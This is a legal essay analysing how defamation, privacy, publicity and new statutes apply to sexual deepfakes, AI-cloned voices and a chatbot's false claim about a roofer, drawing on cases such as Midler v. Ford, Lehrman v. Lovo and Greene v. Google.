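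Her answer seems right for plaintiffs who can prove a loss, since they ask the court only to recognise what happened to them. It is less convincing where the court presumes damage, because the judge then has to say that nudity is obviously discrediting. Few victims have tested either point. Ross cites two recent suits, in Minnesota and California, that include defamation claims over sexual fakes. In 2024, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sued a father and son in Sardinia for €100,000 over a fake video they had allegedly made and uploaded.

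### Emotional distress

A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require an audience, a falsehood or any gain to the defendant. A nude image labelled as fake can therefore support the claim if the colleague it depicts proves outrageous conduct, intent or recklessness, and severe distress.

Case A is doubtful on all of these points. A judge may find it vile, but not extreme, to show an obvious fake to two friends. The man didn't send the picture to his colleague and may have assumed she would never hear of it, so she would have to argue that he recklessly ignored an obvious risk that his friends would talk. Her dread of going to work is real, but some courts will want medical evidence before they call it severe. Each point becomes easier to prove if he posts the picture under her name, sends it to the office or does it again after she asks him to stop.

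Emotional distress claims are weaker for politicians and celebrities. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. A senator who sues over a sexual image labelled as fake therefore has to show a false statement of fact, as in defamation, and the label makes that difficult.

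### What legislators added

A criminal case from Long Island shows how little the older law could do about fake sexual images. Mohlin (2025) recounts that Patrick Carey took photographs from former classmates' social media accounts, put the women's faces on pornographic videos and posted them with the women's full names, addresses and telephone numbers, encouraging viewers to contact them. New York had no statute against such images of adults. Prosecutors could charge him under child sexual abuse material laws only because they found genuine material showing one victim while she was under age. Ross adds that strangers threatened the women in calls and messages, and that some of the women dropped out of school or deleted their accounts.

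According to Jotwell, at least 26 states penalised making or distributing sexual fakes by July 2025. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 new state deepfake laws between January and July 10 of that year, 42 of them on sexually explicit deepfakes. Most of the sexual-image laws that Ross surveys are criminal, and only a few states, such as Minnesota and Delaware, let victims sue.

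The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is genuine or made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act addresses two problems that tort law handles badly. Prosecutors can act for victims who can't afford to sue, and victims can have images taken down without first winning a case.

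Victims still can't recover damages under the Act, and only the government can enforce it against platforms. Goodyear adds that government-only enforcement has led to few cases in similar settings. He also reports that many observers think the Act is probably unconstitutional because it covers too much and makes no exceptions for protected speech.

Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people depicted in sexual fakes sue. The Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, but the House did not, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez reintroduced it in the House in May 2025. It was still pending when Ross wrote, and its future was uncertain. Neither measure would clearly reach Case A, because showing two people a picture on a phone may not count as publication, let alone the kind of online sharing Congress had in mind.

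The need for faster removal became clearer in the winter of 2025–26. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, had few safeguards against users stripping the clothes from people in photographs. People posted the results on X and elsewhere, including pictures of classmates and colleagues. Goodyear puts the total at "millions of sexualized deepfakes". That figure is only an order of magnitude, and it includes many pictures of people who are scantily clothed rather than nude. Some of those may fall outside laws on intimate images, though a woman whose colleagues have seen one may be just as upset. The 48-hour rule also depends on a victim finding the image and asking for its removal, which is slow when pictures are produced on that scale.

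### Sobel's account of the bans

*A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (Sobel, 2026) surveys these laws and shows that most also cover images that a reasonable viewer can easily tell from a recording. Deception therefore can't be what justifies them, although legislators write as though it were, referring to "digital forgeries", "false" images or media "indistinguishable" from "authentic" recordings. Sobel asks what else can justify the laws, and the answer affects whether they will survive in court.

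The privacy torts can't supply the basis for bans on sexual fakes either. In the 2024 draft of his article, Sobel wrote that the typical ban covers material that neither reveals true facts nor asserts false ones, so disclosure and false light both miss it. The right of publicity and appropriation also fit badly, since the person sharing a fake may have gained nothing. Sobel concludes that the bans punish a kind of appropriation, the taking of someone's likeness, but only when the use is highly offensive, a limit he compares to the one in false light. He thinks legislators were right to do this, because sexual fakes harm people whether or not anyone believes them. But he criticizes legislators for describing the wrong in terms of false facts, which left the laws ambiguous.

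Case A illustrates the ambiguity in a statute that covers only images "indistinguishable" from an authentic one. A defendant can argue that nobody could mistake a picture with "AI fake" printed across it for a real photograph. But if the test is whether the underlying picture looks real, the label is irrelevant. If the legislature had plainly banned offensive uses of a person's likeness, the court would not have to choose between these readings.

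Sobel then compares photographs with fakes, using terms from semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning. A photograph or video is evidence of an event that took place in front of the camera. A fake only depicts an event, as a drawing does, however realistic it looks. Laws against sharing genuine nude photographs protect people from the exposure of something that happened, a reason that doesn't apply to fakes.

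The distinction is least clear for nudified photographs, which are still partly a record because they keep the subject's real face and perhaps her pose and surroundings. But in Case A, the recorded part is harmless and already public. The harm to the colleague comes from the part the program invented, so Sobel's point holds there too.

A ban that targets a depiction because it is outrageous, and not because it deceives anyone or exposes a fact, raises a free-speech problem because American courts distrust such laws. Jotwell's review gives the example of written sexual fantasies. The First Amendment generally protects stories about real, named people, however disturbing, including the online writings of the New York policeman whom newspapers called the "cannibal cop". Sobel asks how such a story differs from a fake image that misleads nobody. The difference may be realism, but a court would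 have to explain why realism matters if nobody believes the image is real.

Sobel also looks at other bans on offensive depictions, including laws against burning flags and effigies and laws against "morphed" child sexual abuse material, meaning images of real children altered to look sexual. Several such bans remain in force. He argues that judges hearing challenges to them often avoid the free-speech question by treating a fictional depiction as if it were a factual record. Judges will find this harder to do with laws that expressly cover admitted fakes.

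The law on child abuse images is a partial guide to how courts may treat bans on sexual fakes of adults. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* contrasts an Arizona law, which covers AI-generated images only when they depict an actual child, with a broader Texas law that applies whether or not the child exists. The Texas approach may conflict with *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography. Bans on sexual fakes of adults resemble the Arizona law in requiring a real, identifiable person, which gives legislators a justification other than outrage. But courts have allowed far more regulation of speech to protect children than to protect adults.

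### Does a label reduce the harm?

Sobel's argument assumes that sexual fakes cause harm whether or not viewers believe them. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) reports three studies of what the American public thinks about this. In the main study, a representative sample of US adults judged fake videos that varied in whether they were pornographic and whether they were labeled as fictional. Participants rated non-consensual pornographic fakes as extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their makers.

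A label did not make the pornographic videos seem any less wrong, though other fakes seemed substantially less wrong when they were labeled or when conduct that would damage anyone's reputation, such as illegal drug use, was removed. Since the label changed how participants judged the other fakes, they evidently understood it and thought it irrelevant when the video was sexual, as one would expect if deception is not the main wrong.

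In one of the follow-up studies, participants judged making and sharing a pornographic fake to be as harmful as sharing a genuine intimate image, and slightly more blameworthy. Participants in the other wanted both civil and criminal liability for creating deepfakes. Kugler and Pace conclude that courts should treat bans on pornographic fakes the same way under the First Amendment as bans on sharing genuine intimate images, and leave other fakes to defamation law.

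A later survey in ten countries, which Keren-Paz cites, had less clear-cut results. Respondents considered distributing pornographic fakes especially bad, but they thought sharing genuine intimate images deserved criminal punishment significantly more. So people agree more widely that sexual fakes are wrong than that they are as bad as genuine images.

These studies measure public opinion, not effects on victims. Public disapproval can't by itself answer the First Amendment objection, because people also strongly disapprove of flag burning, which is protected speech. Sobel's premise needs evidence that falsehoods do damage even when people know they are false, and Keren-Paz offers some. In experiments published in 1984, the psychologist Daniel Wegner found that telling people "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" hurt Jeanie's reputation about as much as saying she did. A 2025 study found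 that participants thought worse of someone after watching satire than after watching direct criticism. Neither study used sexual images, but both suggest that people keep associating a person with an act they know is invented.

His example of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub is weaker evidence. Her critics widely circulated a fake sexual video of her. She later had heart palpitations and anxiety that put her in hospital, and she became more cautious about what she published. She could tell that the body wasn't hers, but most viewers may not have been able to. Her illness shows how much damage a sexual fake can do, but not that a clearly labelled one would have done the same.

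### England's tort of misuse of private information

In the privacy tort that English judges have developed, courts consider whether information is private before they consider whether it is true. First, the claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court then weighs that privacy, protected by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, against the defendant's freedom of expression under Article 10. The claimant does not have to prove wide publication.

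Moosavian (2026) argues in *Saving 'Souls'?* that the tort can grow to cover sexual fakes. The UK Supreme Court has confirmed that people can usually expect privacy for their naked bodies and the intimate details of their relationships. English courts already let people sue over false written information about private matters, and Moosavian thinks it would be illogical to refuse the same protection against false pictures and sound. The courts would first have to settle whether people have a right to control any image of themselves, as the European Court of Human Rights has suggested, or only images that reveal something private.

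She also wants to update both stages of the test, because judges designed them with newspapers in mind. At the second stage, she would also have judges ask whether a fake is satirical, whether it expresses hatred or discrimination, and whether viewers can plainly see that it is invented. The label in Case A would then be only one consideration, whereas in American defamation law it ends the claim. A court would probably give little weight to the man's interest in amusing two friends.

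Keren-Paz has a more theoretical reason for ignoring whether a claim is true. He compares private information to a gene that comes in several variants. If someone's body is a private subject, then every claim about it is private, just as every variant of a private gene is. A stranger who announces someone's intimate measurements has invaded their privacy whether or not the measurements are right. A nudified picture is also a claim about the colleague's body, so it invades the colleague's privacy even though it is inaccurate.

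He adds practical reasons. If people could sue in privacy only over true facts, a woman would have to tell the court whether the body in the picture looked like hers, which she doesn't want to discuss. In another of his examples, someone threatens to expose a gay young man from a religious family. To choose the right claim, the young man would have to admit or deny being gay in front of the people he most wants to keep it from. Privacy claimants in England also have more time to sue than defamation claimants and a better chance of an early injunction. And a privacy court never has to decide whether people are right to think less of a woman for being naked, the question Ross has to answer.

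The legal authority for applying privacy law to fake images is not completely secure. Keren-Paz relies on *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), in which the Court of Appeal said that what matters is whether information is private, not whether it is true. Some scholars point out that the case involved a mix of true and false information, so the statement may not settle what happens when everything is false. The court also warned that it might block a privacy claim whose real purpose is to protect a reputation.

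Keren-Paz goes further and would impose liability for "known fakes", meaning images that a reasonable viewer recognises as fake, though he writes, "I think the answer is yes, although I am not certain". One of his examples is a 2015 leaflet for a rock concert in Israel. It showed the right-wing politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, with a swastika-like symbol on her armband and a caption implying that she was a prostitute. He thinks the armband was harsh but fair political comment, but that the nudity had nothing to do with her views. Since people use this kind of attack mostly against women, he argues that it discourages women from entering politics. The leaflet predates the present technology, and its makers cannot have expected anyone to take it for a photograph.

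Two older cases went against the people depicted. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a newspaper article about a computer game showed the faces of two television actors on pornographic bodies. The House of Lords rejected their defamation claim because the text made clear that the pictures were fake. In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights found that an Austrian court had violated freedom of expression by ruling for a politician whose face an artist had used in an obscene painting. Keren-Paz answers that *Charleston* concerned reputation, not privacy, and that the newspaper was criticising the game's makers. The Austrian case is harder for him to answer because it shows that a privacy claim can fail when a court weighs it against political art. The colleague in Case A would have a much easier claim than the actors or the politician, since she is not a politician and the picture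 of her is not political comment.

### Making a fake without sharing it

If the man in Case A had made the picture and shown it to nobody, no American privacy tort would apply, except perhaps appropriation, and neither would a ban limited to distribution. Kirkpatrick, as described earlier, thinks he would still have wronged the woman in it.

Keren-Paz disagrees. He argues that a private fake is like a sexual fantasy, which the law should not regulate even if the person fantasising draws it. Hacking a woman's phone or secretly filming her crosses a physical boundary, but making up a picture of her at home does not clearly do so. A ban would also intrude on the maker's privacy by letting the state inspect his fantasies. In Keren-Paz's view, the wrong begins when the maker communicates the fantasy to the woman or anyone else.

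He attaches two conditions. If the picture gets out, even by accident or through a thief, its maker should be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). He takes the analogy from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. And if the woman learns that the picture exists, she may have a claim even though nobody has seen it. In Case A, these conditions would cover both the showing and her distress when the friend told her.

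Other scholars would make creation itself a crime. According to Keren-Paz, Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak consider it harmful and wrong whether or not the victim ever finds out. The analogy with fantasy is also weaker than it seems because a realistic file, unlike a thought, can leak, and its subject has no way to know whether it exists or how well its maker has protected it. Strict liability would compensate her only after a leak, when the picture might already be on hundreds of sites and its maker unable to pay.

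British lawmakers have moved towards the stricter view. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against making it a crime to create an intimate image without consent. Parliament at first criminalised only sharing fakes or threatening to share them, but Moosavian reports that it has since criminalised creating them too.

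## Cloned voices

The narrator in Case B has a much better claim than the colleague in Case A. An advertiser used her voice to sell mattresses, and both appropriation and the right of publicity forbid taking someone's identity for gain. But a program produced every word of the commercial, so she has to persuade a court that the advertiser used her voice and not merely one like it. American courts faced this problem before anyone could clone a voice, because advertisers used to hire human imitators.

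### The sound-alike cases

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made a series of television commercials for Ford using 1970s pop songs. It hired imitators for the ten songs whose original singers it could not get. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he learned that the job was a commercial. The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Several people who heard the result thought Midler was singing.

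Ford had a licence for the song, and the commercial contained neither Midler's name nor her picture. Copyright law did not help her, because it does not protect a voice and lets people imitate a recording as closely as they like. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, covers a person's "voice", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), Judge Noonan, writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless ruled that Midler could sue under California's judge-made law.

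Noonan relied on a 1974 case about a cigarette commercial that showed a racing driver's car. The driver's face wasn't visible, but some viewers identified him from the car's markings. Noonan reasoned that if the law protects a person's identity when only his car reveals it, it should also protect a voice, which is more personal. People recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone, a habit that voice scammers now exploit. He also asked why the agency had approached Midler, and then coached an imitator, if her voice was worth nothing to it. The value of what the agency took was what the market would have paid Midler to sing.

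The ruling covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan wrote that the court was not forbidding every vocal imitation in advertising.

Tom Waits tested those limits within months. He refuses all advertising work and says so in interviews. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wrote a radio commercial for Doritos in the style of "Step Right Up", his parody of sales patter. The agency rejected a singer with a deep bluesy voice and hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation in a Dallas band. The commercial's musical director had warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. An executive producer asked Carter to tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the result. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay, which makes Doritos, chose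 Carter's. More than 250 radio stations broadcast it.

A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the misuse of his voice, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992). Of the compensation, $100,000 was for the fee Waits could have charged, $75,000 was for damage to his goodwill and future earnings, and $200,000 was for hurt feelings. He had spent days phoning friends to tell them that he was not the singer. Waits thus recovered for lost money and hurt feelings in one claim, which blurs the usual line between the right of publicity and appropriation.

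Frito-Lay argued that it had copied only Waits's style. Waits's lawyer agreed that anyone may copy a style, so the trial judge had to explain the difference between style and voice to the jurors. He instructed them that people familiar with Waits's voice had to believe he was performing, not merely be "reminded of" him or think the singer sounded like him. The jurors also had to find that his voice was distinctive, meaning that its qualities identify it with a particular singer, and that a large number of people over a fairly large area knew it.

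### What the narrator would have to prove

The narrator can plead appropriation or the right of publicity, though which label she uses often matters less than which state's law applies. The advertiser plainly benefited, since it sold mattresses and saved a fee. But the Restatement's appropriation tort covers a "name or likeness", and Noonan read "likeness" in California's statute to mean a visual image. A court that read the tort the same way could reject her claim unless it also accepted, as the Ninth Circuit did, that judge-made law protects other marks of identity.

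Under *Midler*, an audiobook narrator could easily show deliberate imitation, because cloning a voice from recordings is a deliberate act. Showing that her voice is well known would be harder. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, Judge Boochever refused to limit protection to superstars or to exclude singers known mainly to their fans, so a popular narrator may qualify, while a beginner with two titles would not. The narrator is also not a singer, but *Midler*'s reasoning that people recognize a friend's voice on the telephone applies equally to speech. She has a better argument under section 3344 than Midler had, because the voice in Ford's commercial belonged to another singer, Hedwig, whereas a clone built from the narrator's recordings is not any other person's voice.

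New York's statute fits her case best. Under sections 50 and 51, she must prove that someone used her name, portrait, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She does not need to be famous or have an unusual voice. The commercial ran nationally, and she had given permission only to her publisher, for audiobooks.

The other privacy torts add little. The advertiser took the voice from recordings on public sale, so it didn't pry into the performer's private life or reveal private facts. Recommending a mattress is hardly offensive enough for false light. A performer with Waits's public record of refusing advertisements would have a stronger argument, because the commercial would make him look like a hypocrite.

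### Three acts in one lawsuit

People who sue over cloned voices often complain that a company trained a model on their recordings, that it offers a voice resembling theirs, and that someone published a clip in that voice. These acts have different legal consequences, as David Greene's suit against Google illustrates.

Greene, a longtime host on National Public Radio, sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a conversation between two podcast hosts, and Greene alleges that the default male voice has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. He also alleges that Google copied his broadcasts to train the product. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his claims were in substance copyright claims. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

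In July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back in an order, *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). He found that all four of Greene's claims (two for the right of publicity, one for unfair competition and one for unjust enrichment) were based on NotebookLM's output, not its input. Because copyright does not cover a voice, it did not displace the claims. When Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic, Breyer answered that the decision concerned imitation in general, and that Greene's claims were like Midler's "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

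He warned in a footnote that if Greene were arguing that the copying was itself an unfair business practice, copyright law would preempt that part of his claim. Plaintiffs therefore risk preemption of their state claims if they challenge the training, but to challenge the resulting voice they have to prove that it resembles their own.

| Act | Who does it in Case B | Claims that fit best | Main obstacle |
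|---|---|---|---|
| Using recordings to train a model or build a clone | The advertiser, with the supplier's tool | Copyright, breach of contract, biometric privacy statutes | No listener hears anyone, and copyright may displace other claims |
| Offering a voice that resembles someone | Nobody, unless the toolmaker lists the clone for other customers | Right of publicity or appropriation | Proving resemblance and, under *Midler*, deliberate imitation |
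| Publishing a clip in that voice | The advertiser | Right of publicity or appropriation | Proving that listeners recognise her; in some states, a commercial purpose |

In Solove's taxonomy, the training is a secondary use because the narrator sold the recordings for people to listen to. The broadcast is an appropriation.

### Training on someone's recordings

Judge Oetken's ruling in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025) is the fullest so far on these acts. The plaintiffs are the two voice actors whose recordings were supposedly for research. Lovo, which sells a text-to-speech service, paid Paul Lehrman $1,200 and Linnea Sage $400 through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Both later discovered clones of their voices on sale to Lovo's subscribers. Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the whole suit. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the law would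 give them a remedy.

The claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings failed only for lack of detail. The actors alleged that Lovo used their voices "to train Genny", its voice generator, but did not explain what training involves, so Oetken could not tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo might have infringed. He let them try again and said a better explanation might be easy to supply. He also left Lovo free to argue that training was a fair use.

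Oetken rejected the argument that the clones themselves infringed copyright. The Copyright Act permits a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, and he thought the actors were in effect asking for copyright in their voices. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of her actual recordings, which she says the company played beside the clone in a pitch to investors.

The actors' contract claims survived too. Lehrman had asked for a guarantee that Lovo would use his scripts for nothing else, and he received one in writing. Such a promise may be the best protection against training for someone who sold a recording directly to a developer. The narrator in Case B has no such promise because she never dealt with the advertiser.

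Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over this first act, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. Both companies asked federal judges in late July 2026 to dismiss the cases (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). The narrators cannot rely on *Midler* unless they also identify a product that sounds like them.

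Illinois's biometric privacy law regulates the collection of voiceprints, measurements that identify a speaker, so a claim under it doesn't depend on whether a cloned voice resembles the speaker's. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit that accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). But the law doesn't help a speaker if a company copied their voice without extracting anything that counts as a voiceprint.

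#### Is personal data a likeness?

In *Data as Likeness*, Takhshid (2024) proposes a tort claim for people whose data companies collect and use without permission. Takhshid argues that a person's data now make up a digital identity, and that a company which exploits the data appropriates the person's likeness, just as an advertiser does when it prints their face. The theory would cover recordings that a developer uses to train a voice model, even if no product ever sounds like the speaker.

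Calling the data a likeness is meant to help plaintiffs sue in federal court, where the Supreme Court now expects them to show a concrete injury resembling one that courts have traditionally recognised. Plaintiffs in data cases have mostly pleaded intrusion, without much success. If the data is a likeness, they can plead appropriation, which supplies a traditional injury because courts have accepted such claims for more than a century.

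Takhshid quotes Danielle Citron's 2010 objection that appropriation does not apply to companies that leak personal data, because they do not use anyone's name or image for their own advantage. The objection is weaker against a developer, because the developer uses the recordings and profits.

A more serious weakness is that a likeness must let other people recognise the person. The insurance company in *Pavesich* used a particular man's face, which his acquaintances could recognise. If a developer mixes a narrator's recordings with those of thousands of others, the finished voice may remind nobody of her. Similarly, the cardholders who sued American Express lost because the value lay in the sorted list, not in any one name. If courts dropped the recognition requirement, appropriation would cover nearly every business that keeps customer records, and judges are unlikely to stretch a tort about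 advertising that far. A claim aimed at the copying of recordings would also face the preemption problem in Breyer's footnote.

### Offering a voice that resembles someone

Besides training on the actors' voices, Lovo listed Lehrman's clone as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman", used the Snow voice in its own advertisements and gave paying subscribers full commercial rights to whatever they generated. Oetken rejected several of Lovo's arguments and let the actors' claims under sections 50 and 51 go ahead.

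Lovo mainly argued that New York had amended its law to protect digital replicas of dead people, and so must have meant to leave replicas of living people unprotected. Oetken replied that the state's highest court had already treated a computer-generated image as a "portrait" of a living person, so legislators did not need to add living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also worried that a developer could use a short sample to make a permanent clone able to say anything.

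Lovo's use of false names did not defeat the actors' claims either. New York courts dismiss claims over fictional characters who merely share some traits with a real person, but the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their whole voices, not just a trait such as pitch. Oetken thought that excusing a company because it had renamed a stolen voice would create a huge loophole.

Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, because New York allows only one year from the first publication. A new publication restarts that period, and Oetken thought that a clone might keep restarting it by producing new speech. That reasoning could help people who discover a clone years after its release, though Lovo can still contest the dates as the case goes on.

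The actors had stronger evidence than Greene of where the voices came from. By their account, Lovo told their lawyers that it had created both characters from their recordings. Google denies any connection with Greene. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* quotes a Google spokesman as saying that a paid professional actor supplied the male voice. Greene's suit cites a forensic analysis with 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google trained the voice on his recordings, which is weak evidence.

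Greene drafted his complaint to avoid needing that analysis. He alleges that Google, by whatever technical means, deliberately made the voice so similar to his that ordinary listeners reasonably mistook it for his. In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, a request to end a suit because its allegations would not justify a remedy even if true (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Greene still has to prove his case. If Google shows that it hired an actor and was not trying to imitate anyone, *Midler* would be a poor precedent for him, since Ford's agency had set out to get Midler's voice. The use of an actor's voice might also weaken Greene's claim under section 3344, as the use of Hedwig's voice weakened Midler's.

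### Artists' names as prompts

Suno's model composes and performs songs from users' written descriptions. A proposed class action in a Massachusetts federal court alleges that users can type in an artist's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. The musicians rely on the right of publicity under the laws of more than a dozen states rather than on copyright. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), from a newsletter that follows such cases, sets out the arguments and dates.

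Suno asked the court in early November 2026 to dismiss the suit. On November 24 the musicians filed an amended complaint that added sixteen acts, including The Chicks and the estates of two artists. The next day the judge denied Suno's motion "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, since the motion addressed a complaint the musicians had replaced, and Suno can make the same arguments again.

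One of those arguments is that the user, not Suno, types the artist's name. This has some force against the musicians' complaints about a particular song, because a user chose which artist to ask for. It is weaker against the complaint that Suno sells a service that responds to artists' names, because Suno designed the service.

Suno also says that it replaces artists' names with genre descriptions and that its training data have no field for an artist's name. If so, a user who asks for a particular country singer just gets a country song. The musicians dispute that the results are so generic. They could also argue that accepting the name is a commercial use of it even if the singer on the track sounds like nobody in particular, because publicity laws usually protect names separately from voices.

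The argument that anyone may copy a style has the best support in the older cases. Waits's lawyer conceded the point, and the judge instructed the jury that it could award damages only if listeners believed that Waits was singing. Under that instruction, a song that only sounds like something The Chicks might record is lawful. Whether Suno's songs go beyond style is a question of fact that a judge can't settle from the complaint.

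The amended complaint also targets Suno's newer v6 model. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, while the musicians claim the model still imitates them. A licence from a record company would be a defence to a copyright claim over training but wouldn't necessarily give Suno the right to use the singer's identity. Ford had paid to use "Do You Want To Dance" but could still be liable for imitating the singer's voice.

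On November 6, 2026, the companies that control Elvis Presley's music and image sued Suno in a California federal court. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they combine copyright claims with a claim under Tennessee's ELVIS Act and offer nearly fifty recorded examples. They want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets, so the suit challenges Suno's training as well as its songs. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names. That fits its argument in Massachusetts if it blocks the names by replacing them.

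### A Japanese ruling on published clips

Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor with a deep baritone, sued to have TikTok videos deleted that used an AI clone of his voice as the narrator. An anonymous account had posted more than 180 of these videos, about urban legends and paranormal events, and had gathered over 200,000 followers. The account was named "Nanami", after Kento Nanami, a character Tsuda plays in *Jujutsu Kaisen*. The defence argued that the voice was synthetic and only sounded like Tsuda's, and that the videos had not hurt his reputation as an actor.

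On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised for the first time in Japan that publicity rights can cover a voice. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", and regarded unauthorised use as an infringement when it is obviously intended to exploit the voice's commercial appeal (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*).

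Tsuda still lost. The account had closed, so there was nothing to delete, and according to the Tokyo Ticker the court did not decide whether the account had infringed his own rights. The statement about voices was therefore not necessary to the result, and later courts may give it less weight than a ruling that awarded damages. The statement still fills a gap, because Japan has no statute on voices and in 2012 its Supreme Court recognised publicity rights only for names and portraits.

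Unlike *Midler*, the ruling stresses the user's wish to profit from a voice's appeal. It also does not accept that a clone is harmless because it contains no real recording. The ruling would help the narrator in Case B only if her voice has enough commercial appeal for a court to find that the advertiser was exploiting it, rather than just saving the cost of hiring someone.

### How alike, and to whose ears?

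None of these cases establishes how closely a synthetic voice must resemble a real one. The instruction in *Waits* requires familiar listeners to believe that the person is performing. That was a sensible way to separate voice from style when a human imitator either fooled people or did not, but it works badly for a labelled clone. If the mattress commercial opened with "this is an AI-generated voice", listeners would not believe that the narrator had recorded it. Her claim would fail under the *Waits* instruction, even though the clone might be far closer to her voice than Carter's was to Waits's.

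New York's law favors her more, because her claim depends on whether the advertiser used her voice, not on whether it fooled anyone. Oetken's view that Lovo couldn't escape the law by renaming a voice suggests that an advertiser couldn't escape it by calling the voice artificial. The Japan Actors' Union takes the same position in its guide to a draft government report on voices, warning that the words "AI" or "unofficial" do not excuse a copy. This seems the better rule for commercial uses. A label may stop listeners from thinking that she endorses the mattress, but the advertiser has still taken something it would otherwise have had to buy. Actors do sell such permission, as Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey did when they licensed their voices to the cloning company ElevenLabs.

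Courts also have to decide who must recognise the voice. Frito-Lay objected that somebody can identify almost anyone's voice, and the Ninth Circuit answered that the voice must also be widely known. New York has no such requirement, so recognition by friends might be enough there. Lehrman and Sage offered reports from friends and colleagues, and declarations from professionals who are used to hearing small differences of tone and timbre. Professionals may notice both similarities and differences that a radio audience would miss. The best evidence in Case B is probably that a regular client heard the commercial, believed the narrator had moved into advertising and hired someone else.

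Recognition also depends on what listeners expect to hear, as Frito-Lay's experts testified. A viewer who sees "Nanami" on the screen expects to hear Tsuda, and a Suno user who has typed a singer's name expects to hear that singer. A fairer test would play the clip, without names and among similar voices, to people who know the voice. But they would recognize the voice less often than the actual audience did, and a defendant who deliberately supplied the name should not benefit from its removal.

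The breadth of the test also affects people who naturally sound like someone famous. In 2024 OpenAI said it would stop using one of its ChatGPT voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had turned the company down, called it "eerily similar" to hers. If resemblance alone were unlawful, a performer whose natural voice resembles Johansson's or Greene's could not sell it to a technology company without a celebrity's permission. *Midler*'s requirement of deliberate imitation protects that performer, but it also helps a developer who keeps adjusting a synthetic voice to sound like a particular person without ever naming that person.

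## False statements and fabricated conduct

In Case C, a chatbot falsely stated that a roofing contractor had a fraud conviction, and the one person who read the statement hired a different roofer. Most of the privacy torts don't help the contractor, because the chatbot's maker did not pry into his affairs, reveal any true fact about him, or use his face or voice, and it earned almost nothing from his name. Defamation fits his complaint better than false light does, although the name "false light" seems to describe it exactly.

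### One reader or many

Defamation requires only one reader other than the person defamed, and one person read the false report about the contractor. Many courts presume damage when a false report accuses someone of a serious crime, but the contractor may not need that presumption because he lost a job.

Losavio, in *AI, IoT, GPT, and the Need for Resurgent Rights of Privacy*, describes the wide publication required for false light as one-to-many communication, which may exclude an email or text message to one person. But Losavio suggests that a single message might create liability because technology can spread it so easily. The Restatement's test is stricter, and someone choosing a roofer has little reason to share a chatbot's answer widely.

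For false light, the contractor would also have to prove that the company knew the answer was false or was reckless about whether it was true, whereas defamation would usually require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. He never complained to the company, and nobody there had heard of him, so he would struggle to meet the false light standard even if thousands of people had read the answer.

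False light is the better claim when a portrayal offends its subject without making anyone think less of him. Suppose a popular chatbot tells everyone who asks that the contractor, a lifelong pacifist, won a medal for killing enemy soldiers. Many of his neighbours would admire him for it, so he has no defamation claim. But false light, according to the Restatement's comments, which Losavio quotes, requires a "major misrepresentation" of someone's "character, history, activities or beliefs" that would seriously offend a reasonable person in his position. That rules out minor errors such as a wrong birthday, but an invented war record could qualify.

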